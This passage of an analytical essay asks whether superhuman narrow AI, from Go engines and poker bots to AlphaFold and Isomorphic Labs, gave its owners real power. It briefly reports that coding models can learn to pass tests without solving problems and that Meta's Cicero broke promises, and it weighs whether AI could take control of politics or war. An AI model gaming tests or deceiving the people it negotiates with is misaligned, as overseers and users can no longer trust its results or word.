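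But mathematics has no opponent that gets stronger as the learner does, so developers need a large supply of suitable problems. The models also start from human writing instead of random moves. The reward covers only what the checker measures, so a coding model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, and a mathematical proof can be correct but almost unreadable. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* that mathematicians were still trying to understand the solution.

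AI has progressed fastest where results are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warned that it might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Another measure, which tests models without tools, showed no acceleration, though there were too few older results to be sure.

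METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the rate of growth quite solid, changing by less than 10% in every variation tested. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

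The results are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar".

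Ordinary work seems to lie somewhere in between. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. METR's measure uses a similar success rate but gives a much longer task length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation or from which tasks employees choose to hand over, but it is too large to ignore.

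### What the early list leaves out

Researchers chose chess and Go because they were famous and convenient, and programs became superhuman at them early because they were easy to train on. The games' importance had little to do with either. Board games are therefore a badly biased sample for inferring that superhuman skill brings little power. They may well be worse than a random sample, because some of the properties that make a domain easy also isolate it from the world. Losing at Go does no harm during training because nothing outside the game depends on the result, which also means that winning changes very little.

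The bias is weaker for the other domains on the list. Companies had commercial or scientific reasons to care about proteins, advertising and weather, and they found substitutes for a perfect simulator, such as decades of weather records or billions of clicks. These cases are better evidence about leverage than chess is, but they still over-represent tasks where somebody fairly soon records the right answer, or at least a measurable one.

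The same reasoning also gives some reason to doubt that AI will soon take control of anything. Nobody has an exact simulator of a parliament, a war or a negotiation between companies. Real cases are too rare for a program to learn by trial and error, and mistakes have serious consequences. If AI needs millions of attempts to master a domain, the skills that bring the most power may be among the last it acquires.

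Humans, however, apply what they have learned elsewhere to politics rather than learning it from millions of attempts, and a general AI might do the same. The disagreement is then about how much training on checkable problems improves judgement on problems that are hard to check. METR's results suggest that it helps somewhat, or at least that judgement is improving too, though it lags considerably behind performance on checkable problems. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

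## What did superhuman game-playing AI change beyond the board?

Superhuman game-playing AI had its first effects on the players it had overtaken. Many of them became better at their games.

### What happened to the players?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the improvement in Go. They took 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game, and had the Go program KataGo choose its own move in each position. KataGo then estimated the chance of winning after each move. The human's score was 100 minus the percentage points lost by not playing KataGo's move, so a move with a 49% chance of winning scored 97 if KataGo's had a 52% chance. Scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong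 programs became publicly available in 2017.

Players also became more adventurous. For each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence of play different from every earlier game in their database. This move tends to come later as the database grows, but after 2016 it started to come much earlier. The gap in quality between new moves and other moves also shrank. After adjusting for the player and the move number, new moves scored 0.61 points below other moves before AlphaGo and 0.09 points below afterwards.

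Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of the professionals' improvement, but it can't explain all of it. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. I worry more that KataGo was used to rate the moves, since a player who merely picked up the general style of such programs would score better. But KataGo beats professionals, so its style is probably good.

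Go professionals apparently learned little from just watching AlphaGo. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), applied a similar measure to 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. The players improved very little in the nineteen months after Lee's defeat. The gains came after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared, and were concentrated in the first 50 moves. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, but players could enter any position into Leela Zero and see its rating of each option and the moves it predicted would follow. Professionals who could not study with the programs because they were doing military service did not improve.

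The paper concludes that seeing an AI's reasoning helps people more than seeing its actions. That may be right, but Leela Zero also gave players unlimited practice and far more examples, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these from the effect of seeing the AI's reasoning.

AlphaGo's influence on playing style is easy to exaggerate. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the groups of stones and disputed areas on a board depend on one another. These dependencies have grown stronger in professional games, which have become more like those of engines, with a peak in 2016–19. But the rise began around 2008, when the best Go programs were still far weaker than professionals. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,000 games going back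 to 1600 and found that AI had disrupted the mix of openings only modestly and briefly. He looked at the first two moves of each game, so his result doesn't rule out larger changes later in the game.

Professionals as a group could not win more often as a result, but they did play better Go.

Chess players were improving long before machines became superhuman. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, compared professionals' moves with an engine's. They used more than 24,000 games from 1890 to 2014, according to the science news site Scimex. Play improved throughout the twentieth century, and Medical Xpress (2020) reports a sharp rise in the 1990s, as people gained access to chess programs. Stafford points out that accuracy rose faster among players born after about 1980. The oldest of them were seventeen when Deep Blue beat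 Kasparov and had grown up with much weaker programs, so a program probably doesn't need to be superhuman to help people improve. The timing only suggests that programs helped, because modern professionals also play many more games than their predecessors did.

Chess remained popular after engines surpassed human players. Stafford writes that more people play it than ever, and Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in 2022. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably contributed more to this growth than engines did, but engines clearly didn't prevent it. Go also became more popular in Korea after the AlphaGo match, according to Lee Sedol.

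Lee retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with Korea's professional players' association, so AI may not have been the only reason.

Engines also made cheating easy. Shin, Kim and Kim cite figures from Chess.com, which in 2020 was closing more than 500 accounts a day for using engines and had caught 42 grandmasters over the years. In Go, a 13-year-old professional used a program in an online tournament that September and confessed two months later. Her first 50 moves lowered her estimated chance of winning by an average of 1.0 percentage points each, against 2.4 in her other games. Anyone can now download a superhuman engine, so using one during a game gives a player an edge only if the opponent doesn't.

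### What did the owners get?

The games brought in very little money. DeepMind put up a $1 million prize for the match against Lee, won it and gave it to charity. It never sold AlphaGo as a product and retired it from competition in May 2017, after it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. The free programs that professionals now train with came mostly from outside developers who followed DeepMind's papers.

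The owners got attention. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, puts the audience for the match against Lee at over 200 million. Attention can be worth a lot to a research company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind was then best known for a program that had learned to play seven Atari games and outscored an expert human on three of them. Google presumably wanted the people who had built the program rather than its ability to play games.

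AlphaGo's fame probably helped DeepMind recruit as well, though I know of no attempt to measure this. Fame did not quickly make the company profitable. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

Political attention was also of limited use to Google. Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Google's search engine stayed blocked in China.

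### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

Many people compare AlphaGo's effect on China to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into spending far more on science. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country a global centre of AI innovation by 2030 (*China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development*, 2017).

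The comparison seems to come from two professors who had advised on the plan and spoke to the New York Times (Ding, 2018, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*). Quartz notes that the newspaper did not name them. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later applied the phrase to Ke Jie's match in his book *AI Superpowers*, where he stresses that the plan came less than two months after Ke's defeat.

Most of the dates needed to check the claim are in Ding's report and The Diplomat's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018):

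| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council includes AI in "Internet Plus", a programme to spread internet technology through the economy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | Central authorities approve the drafting of a national AI plan, but a list of 15 science "megaprojects" omits AI |
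| October–December 2016 | The Obama administration publishes three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the 16th megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the national AI plan |

Ke Jie's match can't have started the process, because the authorities had approved the drafting ten months before he lost.

Lee Sedol's match is a better candidate. It came four months before the approval, and Elsa Kania, who wrote the article in The Diplomat, thinks it helped prompt the decision. But AI was already on the agenda, though not high on it. It was the last of eleven areas in Internet Plus, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, and the head of the search company Baidu had proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project in 2015. The stated purpose of the May 2016 plan was to carry out Internet Plus, and CSET's translation, *“Internet+”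 Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, contains no reference to AlphaGo.

Pan Yunhe, the engineer whose research the national plan built on, discussed the match at the end of that year in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), but he gave it a fairly small place alongside company takeovers, big data, cheap sensors and the needs of Chinese cities.

The list of megaprojects also counts against the Sputnik story. If Lee's defeat had shocked the leadership, one might expect AI to be on a list published four months later, but it was added only after the American reports. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, Ding says that Chinese internet searches spiked after those reports much as they had after the match, and that some policymakers took the reports as a sign that the US was far ahead in planning. *China's AI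 Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains the national plan by China's economic strategy and its success with 5G, without reference to AlphaGo.

Kania says the match catalysed the plan "in part", which seems about right to me. Ambitions grew afterwards. The May 2016 plan aimed for an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan by 2018. The 2017 plan aimed for a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries worth ten times that. American policy may account for as much of this growth in ambition as AlphaGo does.

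Any political effect AlphaGo had helped Google's competitors. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% the year before. The national plan can't explain all of that jump, because it came out more than halfway through the year.

### Which later systems descend from AlphaGo?

A game program's methods can be useful even if its victories are not. Hassabis credits AlphaGo's approach for many later systems, but some are much more closely related to it than others.

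AlphaTensor, which DeepMind announced in 2022, adapts AlphaZero to play a one-player game. The goal is to multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. For two 4×4 matrices, the obvious method takes 64 and a method from 1969 takes 49. The game starts with an array that represents the whole problem. Each move removes a piece that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when nothing is left. AlphaTensor found a way to finish in 47 moves, but it works only in a kind of arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It also found more practical methods for large matrices, which ran 10–20% faster than the usual ones on particular chips.

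AlphaDev (2023) also builds on AlphaZero. It writes short programs one machine instruction at a time and earns a reward if they are correct and fast. It found sorting routines that were up to 70% faster on very short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted the routines, so many programs now use them without any work by their developers.

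DeepMind used MuZero to decide how much data to use for each frame of a YouTube video. Compression has no opponent, so the developers rewarded MuZero for beating its own earlier results. MuZero reduced the data needed by an average of 4% on the part of YouTube's traffic where Google first used it. That saves a lot of data at YouTube's scale, but it is an ordinary engineering gain. Moving from VP9, the video format MuZero worked with, to its successor AV1 saves about 30%.

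These systems, along with the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, descend from AlphaGo. All of them have a reward that a computer can calculate, and most tackle problems that can be recast as a game with exact rules.

AlphaFold is much less closely related to the game-playing systems. Hassabis says he knew as soon as AlphaGo won that the technology was ready for scientific problems, and DeepMind turned to protein folding. But AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded in 2020, used neither self-play nor a search through possible moves. The AlphaFold team did inherit confidence, experienced people and an owner willing to pay for large experiments. Those may have helped more than an algorithm would have, but they aren't an example of skill at Go carrying over to biology.

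AlphaEvolve, which improves computer code, is also only loosely linked to game-playing AI. It uses language models to suggest changes, tests the results and builds on the best ones. Hassabis compares this with AlphaGo's search for good moves. The comparison is fair but broad, since it would fit almost any method that tries things and keeps what works.

Language models that reason at length before answering share AlphaGo Zero's trial-and-error learning, but DeepSeek could not get an AlphaGo-style tree search to work at scale while developing its reasoning model R1. One difficulty was that text can continue in far more ways than a board game can.

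### Poker and Diplomacy

Libratus won only chips when it beat four leading poker professionals in January 2017, although poker looks like a better route from skill to wealth because the winner takes the loser's money. The program, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips after 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The real prize money, $200,000, went to the professionals.

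Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good strategy includes bluffing at the right frequency. Libratus computed an approximate strategy in advance by playing a simplified version of the game against itself and shifting towards the choices that would have done better. During the match, it recalculated its strategy in more detail for the hand in progress. Overnight, it added responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used to look for weaknesses.

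Two years later, Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker. Computing its basic strategy would have cost about $150 on rented computers. A program like this could probably have made money online for a while. But poker sites ban bots, and people stop playing against someone who keeps winning, so the income would have lasted only until someone found out. Brown and Sandholm kept the code private, partly to protect online poker.

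Sandholm founded a company, Strategy Robot, to apply techniques similar to those in the poker program Libratus to military problems. In August 2018 it received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million. Like poker, military planning involves hidden information and opponents who try to mislead you, so the army's interest was reasonable. There is little public information about what the company delivered. The contract is good evidence that success at poker brought Sandholm's company money and access, but not that the army gained any advantage.

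The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Meta's 2022 program Cicero combined a planner, which predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, with a language model, which wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, a strong result but not a superhuman one. Meta had trained Cicero to be largely honest, though critics later published examples of it breaking promises.

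Patel thinks power depends on abilities like winning people's cooperation, so Cicero is more relevant to the argument about power than a chess engine is. But Cicero's opponents had already agreed to negotiate with whoever was playing, so it never had to persuade anyone to take it seriously. The bargaining was all about territory on one small map, and the alliances ended with the game.

Meta did not turn Cicero into a major product. Brown, who had also worked on it, joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped to develop o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He has said that letting a poker program think for about twenty seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. With o1, OpenAI applied the same broad idea to language by using more computing on each answer.

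Several of the people and companies behind these programs gained a great deal, though the programs themselves gained nothing from winning. I am less sure how much of those gains came from work on games. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation, and reasoning models depend on it at least as much as on anything people learned from Go or poker.

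## What has AlphaFold's skill at predicting protein structures led to?

A protein's shape determines what it does in a cell and which other molecules, including drugs, can attach to it. So when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 proved able to predict these shapes in 2020, many scientists expected large effects far beyond structure prediction. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that Andrei Lupas, one of the biologists who assessed AlphaFold 2's performance, said it "will change everything," including medicine, research and bioengineering.

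### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences. Finding the shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In about fifty years, biologists worked out some 130,000 distinct structures, which cover less than 0.1% of the known sequences.

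A computer can't predict a protein's structure by trying every possible shape. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 of them, so checking 10^13 a second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

AlphaFold 2 relies on evolutionary evidence to narrow down a protein's possible structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that the program first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms. It lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. Positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. Suppose a positive charge at position 12 attracts a negative charge at position 80. A mutation that reverses one charge may survive only in organisms where the other has reversed too, so a correlation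 between the two columns suggests that the positions are close together.

The network also keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions that represents how the two relate in space. Forty-eight successive blocks of the network refine both tables, using each to update the other. The updates to the second table consider three positions at a time, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 10 ångströms apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

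The final part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point, then repeatedly moves and rotates each one. The program feeds the result back into the network for further passes, then outputs the position of each atom and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

DeepMind trained the network to reduce the distance between its predicted atoms and the real ones in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures. It then added the network's most confident predictions, drawn from about 350,000 other sequences, as training examples. The archive was essential, and DeepMind could download it for free. Producing it would have cost around $13 billion, at $100,000 a structure.

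### In what sense is it superhuman?

Every two years since 1994, research groups have competed in a contest called CASP to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to their true positions, and the assessors treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winners' averages rarely rose above 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best entry.

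All of those rivals also used computers, so laboratory work is the more useful human comparison. AlphaFold 2 is far faster and cheaper than determining a structure in the laboratory. It needs about a minute on one graphics chip to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the database search. At that rate, one chip could predict about 43,000 such structures in a month.

AlphaFold is less accurate than a good experiment. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) checked predictions against X-ray data. Among amino acids with confidence scores above 90, the median error was 0.6 ångströms, twice the typical difference between two crystal structures of the same protein. About 10% of these amino acids were more than 2 ångströms out of place. AlphaFold also does worse when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences,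 or when a protein gets its shape from contact with other proteins.

AlphaFold 2 also ignores most of a protein's surroundings, including any small molecules attached to it. This is a serious omission for medicine because most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein, which may change shape as a result. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment.

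### What happened to laboratory work?

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted structures for free, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the number of free structures had passed 200 million. By then an academic team had published *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, which described a method of similar design whose accuracy approached AlphaFold's.

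The economists Hill and Stein used AlphaFold's release to study what happens when one step of research suddenly becomes almost free. They first examined whether it had replaced experimental work. Researchers deposited 61,638 experimental structures between 2017 and early 2024, not counting near-duplicates and Covid proteins, and the rate did not fall after the July 2021 release. The researchers weren't only finishing old projects, since over 60% of deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. They also didn't shift much towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly, although Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that found such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

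Experimenters have used AlphaFold to speed up their own work. Turning an X-ray pattern into a structure is much easier when they can start from the shape of a similar protein. Before 2021, someone had to have already solved that protein's structure, but a predicted structure also works. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where predictions succeeded after every starting point from the archive of solved structures had failed. For proteins that don't resemble any solved one, the use of a similar protein's shape as a starting point rose by 21 percentage points from just under 50%. By early 2024, researchers who used this shortcut on proteins without a close solved relative started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

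The steady flow of experiments doesn't prove that they are still worth the money. Hill and Stein point out that many structural biologists have tenure and may prefer to keep doing what they trained for. However, journals such as *Nature* and *Science* have kept publishing the results at the same rate, and the limits that Terwilliger and colleagues found are good reasons to keep checking predictions. Future models may be good enough to replace experiments.

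### Did research on other questions change?

AlphaFold gave researchers a great deal of new information about proteins whose structures were unknown, but little about those whose structures they already had. Hill and Stein therefore compared the two groups before and after July 2021. They took 546,646 proteins from a database whose curators link each protein to the important papers about it. About 8% had a known structure. For each protein, they counted the papers from 2017 to 2024 on topics other than structure, such as the protein's function or the diseases it affects.

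The two groups had very different starting points. Proteins with a known structure averaged 2.5 papers each from 2017 to 2020 (splitting each paper among the proteins it covered), while the others averaged 0.17. It would make no sense to expect both groups to gain the same number of papers, so Hill and Stein compared rates of growth, using a model of this form:

expected papers = exp(a + bU + cP + dUP)

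U is 1 for a protein that had no known structure and 0 for one that did. P is 1 from 2022 onwards and 0 before. The number b accounts for the initial difference between the two groups, c accounts for changes common to both, and d is the extra change for the newly covered proteins. If d is 0.201, the number of papers on those proteins grew by a factor of e^0.201, or 1.22, relative to the number on the others.

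The ranges in this table are 95% confidence intervals, worked out from the standard errors that Hill and Stein report.

| What they counted | d | Relative change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, counted once for every protein they cover | 0.150 | +16% | +14% to +19% |
| Papers, split among the proteins they cover | 0.201 | +22% | +19% to +26% |
| Papers about a single protein | 0.224 | +25% | +21% to +30% |
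| Early drug experiments | 0.021 | +2% | −22% to +34% |

The effect on papers grew over time and reached 35–40% by 2024.

These are relative changes, and the absolute numbers fell. In the second row, c is about −0.5, which means that papers in the database fell by 39% for proteins with a known structure and by 26% for the others. This is presumably because curators take years to add new papers. The study therefore shows attention moving towards neglected proteins, but not how much research AlphaFold added in total.

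AlphaFold seems to have caused the move. The two groups had followed similar trends until 2021, and in 2024 papers on the newly covered proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on the others did. The estimate falls to between 7% and 17% if a protein counts as already solved whenever a fairly similar one had been.

In one of Hill and Stein's examples, the biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, but her laboratory didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a different protein, which nobody had connected with reproduction, suggested that it joined two others on the sperm to form the complex that the egg protein recognises. The team then had to run further experiments to confirm this.

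### Why did early drug research not follow?

An early step in finding a drug is to test whether candidate molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein counted these tests in a public database called ChEMBL and found no detectable increase for the newly covered proteins. But the data are very noisy. They are compatible with anything from a fall of a fifth to a rise of a third (last row of the table), so drug research could have grown as much as basic research did without the study detecting it. ChEMBL also draws mainly on published work, and pharmaceutical companies keep much of their research private.

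If there really was no increase, Hill and Stein think the more likely reason is that a structure is not enough to get drug research started. A company first wants evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking the newly covered proteins to disease have increased markedly, so drug research may follow, but Hill and Stein call this speculative. They doubt the alternative explanation, that biologists had already worked out the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine. A US National Institutes of Health programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

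### A more favourable study

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab with funding from Google DeepMind, compared the output of researchers and laboratories before and after they first cited AlphaFold 2 with that of similar structural biologists who had not cited it. It also looked at people who had cited other leading advances in the field, both AI and non-AI.

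Researchers who built on AlphaFold deposited experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than baseline. Their structures were also more unusual but had lower resolution, perhaps because unusual proteins are harder to work with. They produced only 2.5% more publications overall, or 5.1% more for laboratories.

The results closer to medicine were mixed. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold, but there was no such association for individual researchers or laboratories. Patents cited the work of AlphaFold users 23–34% more often, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson describe as similar to the effect of the other leading advances. The patent counts are still small, with only 100 citations to papers that directly cite AlphaFold 2.

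Users can have deposited almost 50% more structures even though Hill and Stein found that the total barely changed. If users accounted for a fifth of all deposits (an invented figure), a 45% gain among them would raise the total by only 9%, and a small decline among everyone else would offset that.

But AlphaFold probably did not cause all of the gain. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that scientists who take up a new tool early may be more ambitious or better funded. Even after they matched users with similar non-users, the laboratories that used AlphaFold had more structures and patents on average. Researchers also become users in the data by publishing a paper that cites AlphaFold, so the switch tends to coincide with a productive period.

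Hill and Stein largely avoid this problem because they compare proteins, which don't choose whether their structures are predicted. But if AlphaFold helped chemists design drugs against proteins whose structures were already known, their method would not count that as an effect, because those proteins are the comparison group. Their study is the stronger of the two on what AlphaFold caused, but it could miss a real benefit to medicine that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson would detect.

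### Isomorphic Labs

DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2 and its predictions. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, has mainly tried to make money from the science through Isomorphic Labs, a drug company it set up in 2021. Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and DeepMind. He and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

In 2024 the two companies presented AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. A chemist can use it to see how a possible drug might sit in its target, which AlphaFold 2 could not show. It was less reliable for combinations unlike those in its training data, which new drugs often involve. Isomorphic Labs wrote in February 2026 that understanding structures alone was not enough to design a molecule, because a chemist also needs to know how strongly the molecule binds.

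In response, the company built a private system called IsoDDE. In the company's own tests, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar combinations of protein and small molecule. It also predicted binding strength better than the best physics-based methods, at a fraction of the cost, and found places where a drug might attach to a protein using only the protein's amino acid sequence. Rivals cannot download IsoDDE, as they can AlphaFold 2.

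Investors have been enthusiastic about Isomorphic, and large drug companies want to work with it. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion from Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital, Alphabet and others, bringing its total over three rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company did not disclose its valuation, but Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, cites a Bloomberg report that put it at about $50 billion. Six days after the funding announcement, Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, reported that the drug company MSD would combine its private data with IsoDDE to look for cancer drugs.

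None of Isomorphic's drugs had entered human trials by then. In January Hassabis had expected the first trials to start by the end of 2026. In early November the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said that its drugs were still at the preclinical stage (laboratory and animal tests) and that the company was in its "first innings". In its funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology and said the money would help move the first programmes towards trials.

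AlphaFold's owner has already gained considerable commercial power. Isomorphic can hire scientists, buy computing and get access to other companies' data on a scale that few young drug companies can match. That power depends on what investors expect, and they may be paying for Hassabis's reputation as much as for anything the software has done. Patients have gained nothing from Isomorphic so far, and researchers worldwide have gained more from the part of AlphaFold that DeepMind gave away.

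### How are AI-designed drugs doing in trials?

Other companies have got further. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that, as of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. The term has no accepted definition, since AI may have chosen a drug's target, designed the molecule or only predicted how it would behave.

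Few of these drugs have reached human trials. According to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026), those tested so far tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but the advantage might not last into later phases. Prominent failures include Verge Genomics' AI-identified treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which got no further than an early trial.

A better record in phase 1 only modestly raises a drug's chance of passing all three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe and at what dose, and about 70% of drugs pass. Phase 2 gives the first real indication of whether the drug works, and about 33% pass. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternatives in a larger group of patients, and 25–30% pass. Together, these rates give a drug that enters trials about a 6–7% chance of passing all three phases. If AI raised the phase 1 success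 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, that chance would rise only to 7–9%.

Knowing a protein's structure helps chemists design a molecule that binds tightly to it, and perhaps to little else. The structure doesn't show whether blocking the protein will make a patient better. Many drugs presumably fail in phase 2 trials because blocking their target doesn't help patients.

### How much can one faster step help?

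Structure prediction shows why a spectacular improvement at one task can have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose that working out a protein's structure takes up a fraction p of the time needed to develop a drug, and that a new tool makes this step s times as fast. The whole programme then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If p is 5% and the step becomes instant, the programme speeds up by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A twelve-year programme would finish about seven months sooner. A tool that made the step only ten times as fast would achieve nearly as much, with a factor of 1.047, so a perfect tool adds little over a very good one. The 5% is invented, but the true figure can't be large, because developing a drug takes up to 15 years and many targets already have known structures.

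The formula assumes that researchers carry on with the same projects. It leaves out projects that nobody would have started without a predicted structure, and Hill and Stein's results suggest there are now quite a few of these in basic research. It also treats every programme as a success.

A stronger objection is that structure prediction is only the first of many such tools, and later ones may speed up the other steps. Suppose that designing and testing molecules before trials takes 35% of the time, and that trials and approval take the remaining 60%. If structures are instant and AI also halves the 35%, the whole programme becomes 1.29 times as fast. If AI makes everything before the trials instant, the programme becomes 1.67 times as fast and takes a little over seven years instead of twelve. Any further speedup would require shorter trials.

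AI could help even more by reducing failures. With a 6–7% chance of success, companies must put roughly 14 to 17 drugs into trials for each one that passes. If better predictions about disease doubled the success rate in phase 2, companies would need only half as many. Isomorphic plans to spend part of its new funding on understanding disease mechanisms and preparing for clinical development, which seem to be the right places to look for large gains.

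Hill and Stein expect new constraints to appear as AI takes over more steps, and they call clinical trials a formidable bottleneck. They think even vast improvements before the trials would not guarantee many more approved drugs in the short to medium term.

Some of the time trials take is unavoidable, because doctors have to wait to see how patients fare. The rest depends partly on regulators. Scientists first published the structure of a key HIV protein in 1989 and used it to design drugs that block the protein. The FDA approved the first of these, saquinavir, in 1995. Development took six years instead of the usual 10 to 15 because regulators had created faster reviews in response to the AIDS epidemic.

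## Did AI chip layout give its owner a lasting advantage?

Google has used AI to lay out parts of its own AI chips since 2020. Better chips can train better AI, which might then design better chips, a feedback loop that Go and protein structure prediction lack. If a narrow skill can build on itself until its owner pulls away from everyone else, chip layout is a likely candidate.

### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

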